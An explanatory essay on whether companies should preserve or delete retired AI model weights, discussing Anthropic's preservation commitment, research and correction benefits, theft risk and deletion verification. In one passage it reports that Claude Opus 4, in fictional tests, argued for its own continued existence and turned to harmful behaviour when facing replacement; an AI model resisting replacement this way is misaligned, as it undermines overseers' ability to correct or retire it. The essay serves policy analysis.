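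A capability is something a model can do, such as recognising faces. Everalbum said it had destroyed its models, but many other companies could still recognise faces. Destroying a model's weights does not stop a developer who has never seen that model from building another with the same capability. Removing a capability permanently would require controls on every future model and, for many capabilities, on people working without a model.

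"Extinction" can sensibly describe the loss of a weights file or a model family, but not of a capability. A government that announces a model family's extinction should also say how hard it would be to train an equivalent, just as a statement about variola, the smallpox virus, should mention that scientists could rebuild it.

### Why a company might keep its old models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes this as a cheap first step towards avoiding "irreversibly closing any doors". In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the commitments went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Claude Opus 3,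 retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process.

Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, and turned to harmful behaviour when it had no other option.
- Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
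- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls its most speculative reason.

Research is the strongest reason to keep a model's weights, because nobody can run a new experiment on a model that no longer exists. Storage alone does little for users, who need a running model. Its effect on safety depends on whether models behave better when they learn of the commitment to keep their weights, and the commitment includes no evidence that they do. It is hard to tell whether storage matters for a model's welfare, but it is cheap enough that even a small chance that it does may justify the cost.

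Keeping the weights also lets people correct a mistake. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Perez. It then trained a filter to block the security bypass that had worried the government, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. If the government had ordered the weights deleted, nobody could have restored the models after the problem was fixed.

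Engineers can also use a retained copy to build defences, by finding out which attacks the model is capable of and checking whether a repair stops them. As with variola, though, each use needs a separate justification. A hash is enough to recognise exact copies, and another model of similar ability may be good enough for testing repairs. The case for keeping a copy is strongest while altered copies may still be in circulation. Perez examined 40 sets of rules and other policy documents on AI and found that none fully explained what people must preserve after stopping a system.

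### Why a company might destroy them

The main argument for deletion is that weights that no longer exist cannot be stolen. Theft can be hard to notice because the owner still has the original. A company must guard the weights for as long as it keeps them, even after the staff who understood the model have left. If the company fails, its promise to preserve the weights ends, and a buyer may be less careful with them.

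A company that destroys every copy of a model's weights reduces the risk of theft, even if no outsider can verify the deletion. But a rival government cannot tell whether the company has really deleted the weights, so the claim does not reassure it. Barnett therefore recommends that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should monitor how the developer uses its chips, even if it says it has deleted the model.

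Stored smallpox virus becomes more dangerous each year because fewer people are immune to it. Most stored AI models probably become less dangerous, because people fix the flaws the models could exploit and openly released models catch up with them. A criminal would gain little by stealing a five-year-old model if a better one was free to download. Some old models could still be dangerous, though, because someone could fine-tune them or give them better tools, and some flaws go unfixed for years.

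Keeping the weights is the better choice for most retired models. The case for deletion is strongest for a new model that is too dangerous to release and far more capable than anything publicly available. Anthropic's commitment to preserve weights could cover such a model, because it includes any model in significant internal use and makes no exception for dangerous ones. A better commitment would preserve ordinary models by default, but set a date for reviewing each dangerous model and require a specific reason to keep it longer.
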